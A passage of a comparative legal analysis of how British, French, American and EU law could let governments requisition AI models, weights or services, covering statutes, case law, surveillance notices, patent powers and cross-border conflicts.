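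A British government with a majority may prefer to write a new law anyway. In April 2025 ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would close its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. Ministers could then order a steel company to keep its plant running, and take control by force if it refused. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a company would have far fewer arguments against a similar law for data centres than it would in the United States.

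### The royal prerogative

Ministers also have some powers that do not come from statute. They exercise the royal prerogative, which is what remains of the monarch's own authority and includes powers to defend the country. In 1982 the government used it to requisition ships for the Falklands War, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*.

In 1916 the army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The government argued that the royal prerogative let it do so without paying. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the owners because Parliament had already passed a law on taking property for defence, and that law required compensation. When a statute regulates something ministers could otherwise do under the prerogative, they have to follow the statute and cannot use the prerogative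 to avoid its conditions.

The reasoning is close to the majority's in *Youngstown*, and it would make it harder for a minister to requisition a model under the prerogative. The company would argue that the seven-day and 30-day limits in the Civil Contingencies Act would achieve little if ministers could ignore them. The government would answer that the Act only allows ministers to make regulations and does not abolish the old power to act in a war. The company has the better argument in peacetime, but the outcome is much less certain in a war, since the government requisitioned the ships in 1982.

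In 1942, British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the government owed the company compensation even though the destruction was lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court had decided the opposite about the depots in Manila. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively cancelled the right to compensation.

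That Act covers damage and destruction in war, but not taking property for use. If soldiers wiped a company's servers to keep the enemy from capturing a model, the company would probably get no compensation. If the soldiers took a copy for their own side to run, *Burmah Oil* would still support a claim for payment.

### Surveillance law and AI companies

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers send secret notices to "telecommunications operators". The term is defined very broadly and includes businesses that help people create, manage or store communications, which can pass between a person and a thing. A company whose chatbot receives prompts and stores conversations fits that definition fairly well. The American definition in section 706 of the Communications Act is harder to apply to such a company because it focuses on transmission.

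A *technical capability notice* requires an operator to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants, for example by removing encryption it has applied itself. Such a notice could require an AI company to be able to hand over a suspect's conversations, but it would not require the company to hand over the model.

A *national security notice* is a more promising option for a government. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. Ministers might argue that this includes giving GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, reserved capacity on a model. The weights are harder to describe as a service or facility. An order to retrain a model would also be a strange use of a law about communications, though the wording does not clearly exclude it.

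For either notice, a minister must consider the demand necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The government contributes to the operator's costs. The company usually cannot tell anyone that it has received a notice.

The same Act lets the intelligence services hack into equipment under a warrant to obtain communications or "any other information". Read literally, that phrase covers model weights, and the services would not have to tell the company. But the minister and the commissioner would have to consider whether the government could reasonably get what it needed another way. Secretly copying a law-abiding company's main product would be hard to justify if the government had not first asked to buy access.

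### British patents

The Patents Act 1977 has versions of both American patent powers. Under section 22, the head of the patent office may order that an application not be published if it contains information of a kind that ministers have listed as sensitive for national security. A minister must review the order within nine months of the application's filing and then at least once a year. Breaking the order can lead to two years in prison. Like a US secrecy order, it can be issued only if someone has applied for a patent.

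The British rule on filing patent applications abroad is narrower than the American one. It requires only people living in the United Kingdom to get permission, and only if the application concerns military technology or could harm national security or public safety. They don't need permission if they filed a British application at least six weeks earlier and no secrecy order is in force.

Section 55 lets a government department, or a contractor it authorises in writing, use a patented invention without the owner's consent, a power known as "Crown use". The owner gets paid, and a court sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. During a declared emergency, section 59 widens the permitted purposes to include fighting a war and maintaining essential supplies. As in the United States, a right to use a patented method does not entitle the government to the finished model.

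### Requisition in France

France rewrote its requisition rules in August 2023, in its military spending law for 2024 to 2030. The old rules were scattered across laws dating back to 1877, and many depended on military mobilisation. The new rules, in the Code de la défense, do not require a war or even a declared emergency.

Article L2212-1 lets the government requisition any person or company, and all the property and services needed to meet a threat, by a decree adopted in the Council of Ministers. It applies to present or foreseeable threats to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the population, to French territory or to the institutions of the Republic. It also applies to threats that could justify carrying out France's international defence commitments. In urgent cases, Article L2212-2 allows a quicker requisition by decree to protect the interests of national defence.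 The measures must be proportionate and end when no longer necessary.

Three words in that list would make the French law unusually useful against an AI company. "Services" covers access to a model through an API. "Property" (*biens*) can include intangible things in French law, so the government would not have to prove that model weights are physical goods. "Person" includes individuals, so a decree could order an engineer to help run the model, whereas an American rated order cannot make an engineer stay at work. The decree could not ensure that the engineer did the job well, and a judge would look closely at an order that kept somebody at work for months.

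Copying the weights is again the weak point, because requisition normally suits things the state will use and return, or use up and pay for. If officials kept a copy after the threat had passed, the company could argue that the government had permanently taken its secret. The French constitution protects owners from losing property without "just and prior" compensation, and requisition payments may fall short of that because they cover direct material loss. French law has traditionally excluded the profit the owner could have made, which is most of a frontier model's value.

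The company could go to an administrative court. In an urgent case, a judge has 48 hours to rule on whether officials have seriously and obviously violated a fundamental freedom, such as the right to property.

France's leading AI developer, Mistral, has published the weights of many of its models, and the government can download these. Requisition would matter for the models Mistral keeps private. A separate law lets the state expropriate patents and patent applications for national defence, which goes further than British or American powers over inventions.

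### How the conditions differ

| Power | Trigger | Target | Payment | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | Information, model access, safeguards, sales | None provided for | Court of Justice, with full power over fines |
| UK emergency regulations | A serious emergency and an urgent need | Almost anything | Up to the regulations, but human rights law normally requires it | Courts can quash the regulations |
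| UK national security notice | National security | Services and facilities of a telecommunications operator | Contribution to costs | A judicial commissioner approves it in advance |
| French requisition | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation | People, companies, property, services | Direct material loss | Administrative courts, within 48 hours if urgent |
| US Defense Production Act, Title I | The President thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Orders, materials, services, facilities | The usual price | Federal courts |
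| US plant seizure, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Products and plants | Reasonable price or fair rent | Federal courts |

American law is the most useful to a government that only wants its orders filled first, because the President can use Title I in ordinary times. On paper, France has the easiest route to the weights, because its legal threshold is lower than Britain's or that of section 4882 and its list of what the state can requisition leaves less room for dispute. An American owner has the strongest claim to compensation at full market value.

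Britain relies more on Parliament than on the courts to limit these powers. A company is therefore well protected if Parliament is hostile to the government, but has almost no protection if the government has a large majority and wants to act quickly.

### When the company, the weights and the servers are in different countries

International law gives a state more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The US government can order a Californian company to hand over a file stored in Dublin, and punish its executives if they refuse, but it needs Ireland's consent to send its own agents to seize the file. Irish police could seize it, but the key needed to decrypt it might be in California.

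A government therefore has to ask who within its reach can deliver the model. Britain has a better chance than most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London, and ministers could order its British staff to hand over whatever they control. But DeepMind's parent company is American. If the weights were on servers in Iowa and only managers in California could release them, a British requisition order would secure offices and expertise but not the model. The parent could also cut off the London staff's access within minutes of hearing about the order.

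The EU takes the simpler approach of regulating its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model for sale in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the first information requests went to firms in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission can demand access from the company without locating the servers, and can impose a fine or restrict sales if the company refuses. It has little leverage over a developer with no European customers. A large developer could also leave the EU market, though it would lose a great deal of revenue and could still owe a fine for earlier violations.

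Two governments can also give a company contradictory orders. The US export letter of June 2026 barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models. If the Commission had demanded access to one of them for European testers, Anthropic would have faced a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for refusing and US criminal penalties for complying without a licence. The conflict never arose, because the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 1 July and the Commission's powers began a month later, but another export letter could easily create one.

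Governments sometimes settle these conflicts between themselves. In early 2025 Britain reportedly sent Apple a technical capability notice demanding access to encrypted backups belonging to users around the world. Apple stopped offering that encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the notice before a special tribunal. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though a narrower notice for British users reportedly followed. An American AI company in the same position would want similar help from the US government, though Anthropic could hardly have counted on it in 2026.
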